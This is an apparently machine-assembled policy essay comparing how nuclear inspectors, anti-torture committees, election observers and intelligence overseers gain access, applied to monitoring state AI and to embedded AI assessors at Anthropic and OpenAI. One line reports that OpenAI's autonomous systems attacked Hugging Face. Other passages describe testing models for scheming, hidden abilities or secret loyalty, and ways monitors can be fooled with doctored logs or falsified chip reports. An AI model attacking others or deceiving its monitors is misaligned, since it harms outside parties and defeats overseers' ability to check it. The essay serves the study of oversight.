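The jobs overseers hold before and after their terms can affect their independence. Astri Aas-Hansen chaired the EOS Committee until 4 February 2025, when she became justice minister, responsible for the police security service she had been overseeing. Her successor, Grete Faremo, and the deputy chair, Kristin Krohn Devold, are both former defence ministers. Former ministers know where to look and are hard to intimidate, but they may also see the services' habits as normal. An overseer who hopes to join the government also has a reason to avoid a fight with it. A waiting period of a few years between ministerial office and oversight, in either direction, would help, though it would exclude some experienced candidates.

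### The dismissals from the US privacy board

Governments can also remove overseers. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and can read classified files. The president appoints its five members for six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In 2014, the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis, and Congress ended the programme the following year.

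In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, two short of a quorum, so the board could no longer open new investigations or issue reports as a body. It also lost the technical expertise of Edward Felten, a computer scientist. The dismissals affected people abroad too, because President Biden's 2022 surveillance order, which reassured Europeans about their data, relied on the board to review its new complaints procedure.

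Felten and another dismissed member, Travis LeBlanc, sued. By law, members had once served at the president's pleasure. Congress later deleted that provision but never explicitly required the president to have a reason for dismissing a member. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the board's independent role implied such a requirement and that the dismissals were unlawful. The next day, in a separate case, the Supreme Court let Trump keep two dismissed officials of other independent agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order, so Felten and LeBlanc stayed out of office during the appeal.

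Even a final victory could not bring back the investigations the board would have carried out in the meantime. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that intelligence agencies' use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is eroding the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. Congress created the board to examine questions like this one.

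A law for an AI monitor should therefore state the grounds for dismissal. In Britain, removing the Commissioner mid-term normally requires a vote in both houses of parliament. The law should also let the remaining members and staff keep investigating and reporting when seats are empty, which would be just as useful because a president would gain much less by emptying them. Neither rule is certain to survive in the United States, where courts have been giving presidents more power to dismiss officials. A monitor that belongs to Congress, like the auditors who reviewed the Pentagon's AI, would be safer.

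### OpenAI's offer to overseers

In August 2026 OpenAI offered overseers some of the tools they lack. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises democratic governments' oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for using its models. OpenAI also plans to test tools that help reviewers reconstruct an AI-assisted decision from its records, including officials' inputs, the model's outputs and the other software the model used.

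Five million dollars could make a difference to a small overseer. It is roughly the EOS Committee's annual budget, though OpenAI would divide the money among several bodies. The tools would also address a real problem, because inspectors working by hand cannot keep up with systems that make thousands of decisions a day.

The Declaration of Principles bars election observers from taking money from the government they observe and excludes people with economic conflicts of interest from missions. OpenAI is not a government, but it supplies AI to the Pentagon and would lose business if an overseer found its models unfit for military use. An American overseer that followed the Declaration's reasoning would probably have to decline OpenAI's credits, at least for reviewing systems that run on the company's models. Using the credits to review a competitor's system would also be awkward, because OpenAI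 might profit from a bad result.

Credits also run out, and an overseer that has trained its staff on one company's tools must then pay for those tools or retrain them on another's. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible, which would make switching easier. A model that reviews the work of a similar model may also miss the same things. An overseer could test for this by planting known abuses in a copy of a log and comparing how many each company's tools find.

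The biggest difference between the offer and the Declaration is over publication. Election missions must publish their findings, whereas OpenAI says that findings made with its tools will "remain available only to authorized government officials". This condition is partly sensible, because the overseers would control the evidence and findings, so OpenAI could not edit or leak them. But taken literally, it would rule out the public tier of two-tier reporting. The CTIVD could hardly accept that, because Dutch law requires it to publish its conclusions unless they contain state secrets. Any overseer that takes the help should first get written confirmation that it may publish whatever the law allows, including how much it received from OpenAI and what it used the money for.

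## Nuclear and prison inspections: access granted in advance by treaty

National overseers get their standing access from the law of the country they watch, and that country can change the law. A treaty makes access harder to withdraw, because a government that breaks it must answer to other governments. Two international inspection systems rest on such treaties, one for nuclear material and one for prisons, police cells and other places where governments hold people. Their inspectors don't need a new invitation for each visit, but in return they accept limits that election observers do not face.

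### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. These states also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, begin with the state's own declaration of what material it holds and where.

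Inspectors audit that declaration much as an accountant audits a warehouse. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should end with 90 kg. If inspectors measure only 82 kg, 8 kg is missing. Measurements are never exact, so inspectors have to judge whether error could explain a gap. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because stray particles can reveal work that the state never declared.

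A gap of 8 kg of plutonium would be alarming, because the IAEA treats that amount as a "significant quantity". The agency defines this as roughly the amount at which the possibility of someone making a bomb can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

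This threshold determines how much inspectors have to check. In a store of 200 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief would have to empty four to get 8 kg. An inspector who measures 87 canisters at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. If the inspector had to detect the emptying of a single canister, a 90% chance would require measuring 180.

The type of material also determines how quickly the agency aims to detect a diversion. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that detection should take about as long as a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. The agency's goals are one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is a compromise,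 because the agency estimates that a state with the metal ready could make the parts in seven to ten days.

Accounting cannot find material that a state never declared, and an AI inventory has the same weakness. In the 1980s inspectors regularly confirmed Iraq's declared stocks while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which states declare much more and inspectors can visit more kinds of places. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. States can choose whether to sign the protocol.

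### Answering the question without showing the secret

Factories and military bases contain secrets that have nothing to do with nuclear material. The Additional Protocol therefore provides for managed access, under which the host may hide sensitive things as long as inspectors can still find out whether undeclared nuclear material is present. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more detailed version. A host can cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers, and inspectors can choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing the whole building. Because the host does not know which rooms they will pick, it cannot safely leave evidence in any of them.

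From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a stricter method for inspecting material from dismantled warheads. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, a computer compares the result with an agreed threshold, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light, so the weapon's design stays secret. But both sides have to trust the computer. The host fears that it leaks secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. The three parties never put the method into routine use.

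Managed access would suit a monitor of state AI quite well. The monitor could write a program that reads an intelligence agency's search log and reports only how many searches lacked a warrant number, or how many concerned members of parliament. The agency could first inspect the program to make sure it revealed nothing else, and the monitor could check the log against a hash filed earlier to confirm that it hadn't been altered since. But the monitor could use these counts only to decide where to look, and somebody would still have to read the underlying files.

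### Who is exempt, and what happened in Iran

The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. They do not have to accept safeguards, though each has volunteered some facilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the IAEA's conclusion for these five states, which covers only "selected facilities" and allows for material the states had withdrawn from inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept checks only on particular items.

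The five nuclear-weapon states would not have agreed to a treaty without this exemption. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, whose systems most need watching, and inspect countries that mostly buy from them. It might also be unstable. India rejected the nuclear treaty as discriminatory and developed nuclear weapons.

A state that has accepted inspections can later stop them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA while remaining a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but a September deal to restore wider access collapsed after UN sanctions resumed. At the start of 2026 the agency still could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, and war broke out again that year.

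The agency at least knew what it had lost sight of. It had estimated the stock at about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which comes to

440 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

Inspectors had kept account of Iran's uranium for years, so they could learn much more from its refusal than from a refusal by a government that had never let anyone in. Earlier inspections would give a monitor of state AI some of the same benefit, but its baseline would go out of date much faster than a record of uranium.

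### What an AI inspector could count

The specialised chip is probably the best equivalent of plutonium for AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a register of them would hardly affect the rest of the industry. Manufacturers could report serial numbers and buyers, and inspectors could visit the buyers and count their chips. Smuggling would leave gaps in the register, as it already does in US export controls.

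Large data centres are also hard to hide. O'Gara and colleagues put a typical cluster for training a leading model at more than 100,000 chips. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that comes to 150 megawatts, as much as a small city uses. Analysts of satellite images look for long halls, new electrical substations and rows of cooling units. They can estimate the power supply from the number and size of the cooling units, and then work out roughly how many chips the building could hold. Infrared images can help show whether the data centre is running. None of this requires a government's permission, but the method works badly if a state puts its chips underground or spreads them over many ordinary buildings.

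Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder. O'Gara and colleagues examine chips that could report how much computation they had done, prove which other chips they were connected to, confirm their location, or run only with a licence. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a puzzle that only that chip can answer. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light travels 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways. This could show that a chip had not left Europe, but not whether it was being used to forecast the weather or read people's mail.

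These mechanisms all have the same weakness when a government owns the chip, because it may be able to open the chip, extract its secret keys and falsify its reports. O'Gara and colleagues regard protection against such attackers as an open research problem, and they expect changes to chip designs to take a long time to reach production. They also warn that careless design could leak trade secrets or give governments a new means of surveillance. For now, inspectors could count chips, study satellite images, read sales and electricity records, and interview staff, but they could not rely on data reported by a chip that a hostile state controlled.

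### Why the books always balance for software

The accounting formula fails completely for the AI model itself because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Nuclear accounting works because anyone who takes plutonium leaves less behind. If an agency starts the year with one approved copy of a model, receives none and sends none away, it should end the year with one copy. An inspector who finds that copy will record nothing as unaccounted for, even if an official copied the file to another network in March.

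One copy is also enough to do harm, so an AI inspector could not rely on a threshold like the 8 kg figure that lets nuclear inspectors measure 87 canisters instead of 180. The AI inspector would have to find a single file that fits on a portable drive.

The copy still needs chips to run on, which is why most proposals call for counting chips instead of models. This makes sense for training, which takes an enormous amount of computation. If a chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 100,000 chips need about 39 days to complete the 10²⁶ operations that an earlier US rule used as its threshold. But a government needs far fewer chips to use a finished model against its own citizens.

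Suppose a security service wants a model to read 10 million private messages a day, each about 200 tokens (fragments of words) long. The model uses 100 billion parameters, the numbers that it learned in training, and needs about two operations per parameter for each token. The daily work is

10,000,000 × 200 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²⁰ operations.

The same chip completes about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, so 16 chips, which fit into two servers, would be enough. No satellite would detect them, and inspectors looking for large training runs would have no reason to ask about them.

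### Reassuring rivals and protecting citizens

Better chips would not close this gap, because arms inspectors work for other states. They find out what a government holds so that its rivals need not fear an attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this aim to AI by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, since an adversary that feared this might start a war to prevent it. Some of their options, such as public commitments or instructions in AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, would need no technical breakthrough. They consider other options speculative because the technology does not exist yet.

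A US government could do all this, satisfy inspectors from Beijing, and still use the same systems to identify its critics at home. Beijing would have little reason to object. Rival governments might even agree to exclude police and domestic intelligence from the inspections, since neither would want the other looking there. Data about chips could still help a domestic monitor, for example by revealing a police data centre that appears in no inventory. But the monitor would need the right to go in and ask what it was for, and an arms treaty would probably give that right only to foreign inspectors, who would be checking for something else.

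Patell and Guest also describe a "power shift problem". Keeping a promise may be in a state's interest today but not once AI has made the state much stronger, and its rivals know this. Citizens have the same problem when their government promises access to inspectors. A government might accept inspectors while its AI is weak and throw them out once the AI is good enough to keep it in power.

### Visits to any place of detention

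The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) examines how a state treats the people in its power. It is part of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (1987) requires each state to permit visits to any place in its jurisdiction where a public authority deprives people of their liberty. After notifying the government that it intends to visit the country, the committee may enter any such place at any time, move around freely and talk to prisoners in private.

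A government can object only to the time or place of a visit, and only in exceptional circumstances. Its grounds must be national defence, public safety, serious disorder in the place of detention, a person's medical condition, or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. It must immediately negotiate another arrangement, such as moving the prisoner somewhere the committee can go, and meanwhile give the committee information about that person. A similar rule would be useful for secret AI systems, because an agency could invoke national security to change how an inspection happens but not to prevent it.

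The committee made 22 visits in 2025, eight as part of its regular programme and 14 in response to particular concerns, according to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026). It can act quickly. Public demonstrations began in Türkiye on 19 March, as the CPT's *News 2025* (2025) records, and on 7 April a delegation began visiting police cells and prisons in Ankara and Istanbul. Election observers who needed an invitation, an assessment and accreditation could hardly have arrived within 19 days.

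The committee's remit covers any place where the authorities hold people, whatever the state calls it, including psychiatric hospitals, airport holding areas and children's institutions as well as prisons. In 2025 the committee visited a prison in Austria and another in Switzerland to interview people whom courts in Liechtenstein had sentenced. An AI monitor's remit could likewise cover any system that helps an authority decide whom to search, detain or attack, even if the agency calls the system a pilot or denies that it is "high-impact". A treaty would also help when an agency runs its software in a data centre abroad, as long as the other country had joined too.

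In other respects prisons are much easier to inspect than AI systems. In one prison, the committee found four men in a cell of 6 square metres, or 1.5 square metres each, against its published minimum of 4, which anyone can check with a tape measure. Prisoners also know they are being held and can describe their treatment, while someone whom an AI system has singled out may never find out. An AI monitor would have to use logs and case files in place of private interviews, and then trace some of the people in them.

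### Secret reports and twelve public statements

In return for this access, the CPT must send its report to the government and may publish it only if the government asks. Members must keep what they learn confidential even after they leave office. The committee describes its role as helping states prevent abuse, not condemning them.

Most reports are published anyway. By the end of 2025, the CPT had sent governments nearly 550 reports, of which 46 remained unpublished, according to its own figures. Half of those 46 were about Russia, which had released only four of 27. By February 2026, 20 states had agreed to the automatic publication of all future reports. But a government can still delay publication for years. The CPT (2026) could not publish its findings from a 2018 visit to Turkish psychiatric hospitals until October 2026.

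If a state refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the committee's only sanction is a public statement, which requires a two-thirds vote of its members. The CPT's *Public statements* lists 11 from 1992 to July 2024, and the committee issued a twelfth that November (CPT, 2024). Five of the twelve concerned Russia, two Turkey, two Bulgaria, and one each Greece, Belgium and Azerbaijan. The committee has issued about one statement for every 45 reports.

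It is hard to tell how well these statements work, because the committee issues them in the worst cases and other things change at the same time. In its first, in 1992, the committee declared that torture in police custody was widespread in Turkey, and it issued another in 1996. Altiparmak, Carver and Handley, who studied torture in Turkey over 30 years, found that it remained extremely common through the 1990s and declined after reforms around the turn of the century. They attribute the reforms to political changes, including Turkey's hopes of joining the European Union. The statements may have helped the EU decide what to ask for, but they did not end the torture by themselves.

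Azerbaijan is the most encouraging recent case. According to Turan's *Azerbaijan refused to cooperate with another structure of Council of Europe*, the government had not answered letters from the committee's president, and the committee had heard that its delegates might be in danger. In July 2024 the committee published its statement together with its report on a 2022 visit. A delegation visited Azerbaijan's police stations and prisons again in autumn 2025. The CPT's *Council of Europe anti-torture Committee holds high-level talks in Azerbaijan* (2026) reports that the committee's president met the interior minister in Baku the following April. Access returned after the statement, but that does not prove that the statement caused it or that the police behave any better.

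Russia did not change its position after the five statements. In October 2025 it announced that it was leaving the convention, and its departure took effect on 1 November 2026. The committee had made 30 visits there, but none after 2021, even though Russia remained bound by the convention for almost five more years. A right of access is of little use to inspectors if a government ignores it and other states do nothing. Still, the Russian rights group Crew Against Torture credited the convention with easing prison overcrowding, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Quit Europe's Anti-Torture Convention* (2025). The committee's confidential reports may therefore have improved prison conditions even though Russia kept most of them secret.

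Other governments could strengthen the sanction by acting on it, but they have been slow to do so. In 2011 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Committee of Ministers, which represents member governments, to discuss public statements urgently. The ministers agreed in principle. Six years later, the assembly complained in *Recommendation 2100 (2017)* that the ministers had not put the one statement issued since then on their agenda.

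### What each regime gave up

| | Election observers | Nuclear inspectors | Anti-torture committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | In practice, a new invitation for each election | A safeguards agreement that stays in force | A convention that stays in force |
| What they gave up | Any guarantee of getting in | A right to inspect the five recognised weapon states, and any interest in how a state treats its citizens | The right to publish reports without the state's consent |
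| What they kept | Prompt public findings | Their own measurements, cameras and seals | Their choice of place and time, and private interviews |
| What they can do about a refusal | Stay away and say why | Report it to the IAEA's board, which can refer the state to the UN Security Council | Make a public statement |

The nuclear bargain would work poorly for a monitor of state AI, because it would exempt the most powerful governments and give inspectors the wrong task. The anti-torture committee's bargain is better, but secrecy would weaken an AI monitor more than it weakens the committee. Most prisoners are eventually released and can talk to journalists, and their families and lawyers may visit them before then. The public can therefore learn something about a prison even if the official report stays secret. The monitor's report might be the public's only source of information about a classified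 AI system.

An AI monitor could reverse the committee's rule, so that each report became public after six months unless the government persuaded a judge that particular passages had to stay secret. Governments would resist this more than the original bargain. Some might eventually accept it, as 20 states have accepted automatic publication for prisons, but most of those states had dealt with the committee for many years first. A new monitor might have to start with confidential reports under a treaty that sets a date for the rule to change, because a government comfortable with secrecy has little reason to renegotiate later.

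So far, governments have not agreed to either bargain for AI. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, gives nobody a right to visit, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

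## Low-quality election observers and embedded AI assessors: protecting independence

When no treaty gives inspectors a right to visit, the party under scrutiny usually decides whom to let in, and it can choose people who won't look very hard. Governments have done this with election observers for decades. AI companies have recently started to admit outside evaluators too, largely on their own terms. These evaluators monitor companies, not governments, but few other outsiders examine the most advanced AI systems so closely.

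### Observers who approve of flawed elections

Researchers use the terms "shadow" and "zombie" observers for groups that observe an election without a serious method and usually endorse it. In 2017 the political scientists Debre and Morgenbesser examined how regimes that hold elections but tilt them heavily use such groups to look legitimate. Morgenbesser names eleven countries where shadow groups have worked, including Azerbaijan, Cambodia, Egypt, Russia, Rwanda, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, and considers the list incomplete.

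In *Zombies Ahead*, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) used data on election observation from 2000 to 2020 to explain why low-quality monitoring has spread. They found that countries with closer ties to Russia and members of regional organisations made up mostly of authoritarian states were more likely to host low-quality observers. These findings are correlations, and a government close to Moscow may also have more to hide, so it might look for friendly observers whoever its allies were.

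Low quality is difficult to define without labelling every lenient verdict as bad. One check in the *Supporting Information for "Zombies Ahead"* avoids this by counting an organisation as low-quality if more than two-thirds of its reports are missing. Anyone can apply that test without forming a view of the election. The test cannot separate dishonest groups from disorganised ones, but the public learns little from either.

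A new observers' organisation started up in Moscow in April 2026. Given the link with Russia that Bush and colleagues found, people would be wise to ask who funds it and how it selects polling stations before they rely on its verdicts. Its location does not prove that those verdicts will be worthless.

Established organisations can also be too lenient. According to an analysis of elections in Chad and Benin published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, none of the African regional organisations that sent missions condemned the incumbent. The analysis argues that these organisations belong to leaders who value stability for political elites above democracy, so they seldom criticise a president who weakens elections gradually through new laws and intimidation. They are more willing to act against a president who causes trouble for neighbouring countries. In 2017,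 West African leaders used Gambian president Yahya Jammeh's clumsy attempt at rigging as a pretext to force him out. A state AI monitor run by governments that buy the same surveillance tools as the states it assesses could be just as reluctant to criticise those states.

### How a second verdict can cancel the first

After Kazakhstan's presidential election in 2005, ODIHR found that the vote had fallen short of OSCE commitments, but observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, approved of it, so the government could quote the verdict it preferred. In Peru in 2000, by contrast, every invited mission condemned the election. Protests followed, and President Alberto Fujimori resigned that November. A video of his intelligence chief bribing a congressman probably did more to bring him down, though.

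*Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) found that conflicting judgements make people less certain about whether misconduct took place and whether observers are reliable. The doubt about observers is what makes a friendly verdict so useful to a government.

Suppose 40 of 100 elections are fraudulent. A careful mission condemns 36 of those 40 and three of the 60 honest ones. The chance that an election it condemns is fraudulent is therefore 36 out of 39, or about 92%.

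Now the government invites a second group, which approves of everything. A voter who knows this can ignore the group. But the government tells voters that the second group is the careful one, and that the first condemns every election it sees. If that were true, a split verdict would mean that the careful group had approved, which happens in four fraudulent elections and 57 honest ones. A voter who finds both stories equally likely has to combine them:

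(36 + 4) ÷ (36 + 3 + 4 + 57) = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%.

An observer group friendly to the government can cancel a careful mission's work without persuading anyone that the election was honest. It only has to make voters so unsure which observers to believe that their estimate of the chance of fraud returns to what it was before anyone observed the election. With a secret AI system, voters would find it even harder to decide, because they could not compare either verdict with what they had seen for themselves.

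### How the Declaration's defences have held up

The Declaration of Principles is meant to prevent this with rules on money, staff, conflicts of interest and methods. Several organisations that take the rules seriously have worked fairly well. ODIHR publishes its methods and final reports, and it stayed away from Tajikistan when it could not get proper access.

The ban on money from the observed government is harder to apply. All OSCE states pay into the organisation's budget, so ODIHR receives a little from almost every country it observes. This does limited harm as long as no single contribution is large enough to matter, but it becomes a problem when a major contributor such as the United States demands cuts. The rule on disclosing funders is also weak, since a mission has to name them only on reasonable request.

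Conflict-of-interest rules have failed even within an organisation that endorsed the Declaration. In 2013, parliamentarians from the Council of Europe's assembly and the European Parliament called Azerbaijan's presidential election free, fair and transparent, while ODIHR reported serious flaws. In 2018, investigators appointed by the Council of Europe's assembly reported strong suspicions that some of its members had acted corruptly in Azerbaijan's favour. Signed conflict-of-interest statements offer little protection unless someone checks them.

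The Declaration's biggest weakness is that it binds only organisations that choose to endorse it. A government can invite others, such as the CIS, which has its own election standards and never endorsed the Declaration. In ACE Project's *"Zombie" election monitors*, an online discussion among election specialists, one participant suggested challenging weak groups over their lack of method and encouraging them to sign. That could improve groups that lack skill, but a group that intends to mislead could sign and ignore the rules, which would make other groups' signatures less informative. Another participant, Charles Obot, complained in 2017 that even well-known missions often give critical reports to the government and never publicise them widely.

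### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have borrowed a different model, the resident bank examiner, who works inside a large bank on behalf of its regulator. In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic on similar terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like" access. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators like these, who work within a company and see much of what its staff see.

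According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic gave the six-member METR team desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk team. The six can study how Anthropic trains a model and how its safeguards behave, instead of testing only the finished product. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legal advice and the internal design of its models. The six must keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

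METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR can then state publicly what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. At the lowest of its three levels, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees and must approve anything the evaluator publishes.

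Because government agencies are customers, the exclusion of customer data means METR would probably not learn how an army uses Claude, even if Anthropic knew. METR could still help detect a model trained to be secretly loyal to one person, because the evidence might be in the training process, which METR can inspect before any government receives the model.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed on 16 November and named four assessors, each studying a separate subject: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

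Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, runs the largest project whose terms have been published in detail. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unflattering. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

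Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides each request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be its most advanced. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, much as readers with security clearance do when an intelligence overseer issues classified and public versions.

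Critics think these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read the internal messaging system, where staff discuss problems. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz seems right that the pilot is welcome, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, and that it also breaks the earlier promise.

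| | Election observers under the Declaration | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Every stage of the election and all its technology | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team, with set exclusions | Set separately for each project |
| Choice of staff | The mission's alone | A team of six under an enforceable contract | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Money and equipment | None from the observed government | Desks and computers from Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides desks, equipment and computing |
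| Redaction | None | Agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information |
| Veto or delay | None | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Right to describe its own limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, at Apollo and Transluce |

On paper, election observers have better terms than embedded AI assessors on nearly every point, though the procedure they ask to see is already mostly public. The most useful part of the AI companies' arrangements is the assessors' right to describe the limits on their work, because this reveals no company secrets and helps readers judge how much weight to give a finding.

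### What METR has been able to report

The newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The point about authority is correct. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and could end the arrangement, as a government can stop inviting election observers, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

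METR has nevertheless published criticism that a friendly observer would have left out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, noting that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In October it reviewed another of the company's risk reports and agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

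The next assessment, in which METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, went less smoothly. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version of the same document and calculated from one of its indicators that the figure was 1.97. The public statement was literally true but quite misleading, and only someone with access to the private version could have shown this.

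But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company argued that the details could help its competitors go faster, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment, a broader right than its October announcement describes. The episode is therefore a poor test of the new terms, but better evidence of what happens when the party under examination can redact broadly.

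Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Under the Declaration, a host government that closed one stage of an election halfway through would break the conditions of the mission.

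### Few experts, and most of them connected

Election observation requires training, but thousands of people can do it. Few of the hundreds who observed Hungary's election would have wanted a job at a Hungarian polling station. Far fewer people can judge whether a powerful AI model is hiding its abilities, and the companies that build such models want to hire those who can.

Paul Christiano's career shows how closely AI companies and their assessors are connected. He led a safety team at OpenAI, then founded the research group whose evaluation project became METR, and in 2024 joined the US government's new institute for testing AI. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had also worked at OpenAI. During METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, one team member disclosed having declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for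 more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire turned it down.

None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. People who have built these models know where the problems are likely to be, just as former defence ministers know how an intelligence service works. But SE Gyges notes that METR has acknowledged its staff's strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Professional rules would normally stop accountants from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

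Assessors also depend on the company's equipment. METR took no payment for its 11 weeks, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The Declaration tells observers to refuse this kind of infrastructural support. An AI assessor often has no alternative, because the company won't let its secrets leave its premises and an outside group could not afford the computing. A monitor inside an intelligence agency would have the same problem. The monitor could at least bring its own analysis software, repeat some results on a machine the agency does not control, and publish a list of everything it accepted from the agency.

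Money creates a more obvious conflict at Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic hired in September as an embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, an average of $200 million a year, or about 40 times the annual budget of Norway's EOS Committee. Anthropic itself said the money should come from a pooled fund or governments, but that neither source exists yet.

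A government monitor would recruit from the same small group of experts and lose anyone who could not get or did not want a security clearance. Those who remained might hope to later work for the agency or its suppliers.

### Would several monitors be better?

Having several monitors protects against capture much better if they use different evidence, such as one that reads logs, one that interviews staff and one that follows contracts. Suppose three monitors each have a 60% chance of discovering an abuse. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. But if the agency gives all three the same doctored log, that chance could stay at 40%, because they would miss the abuse for the same reason.

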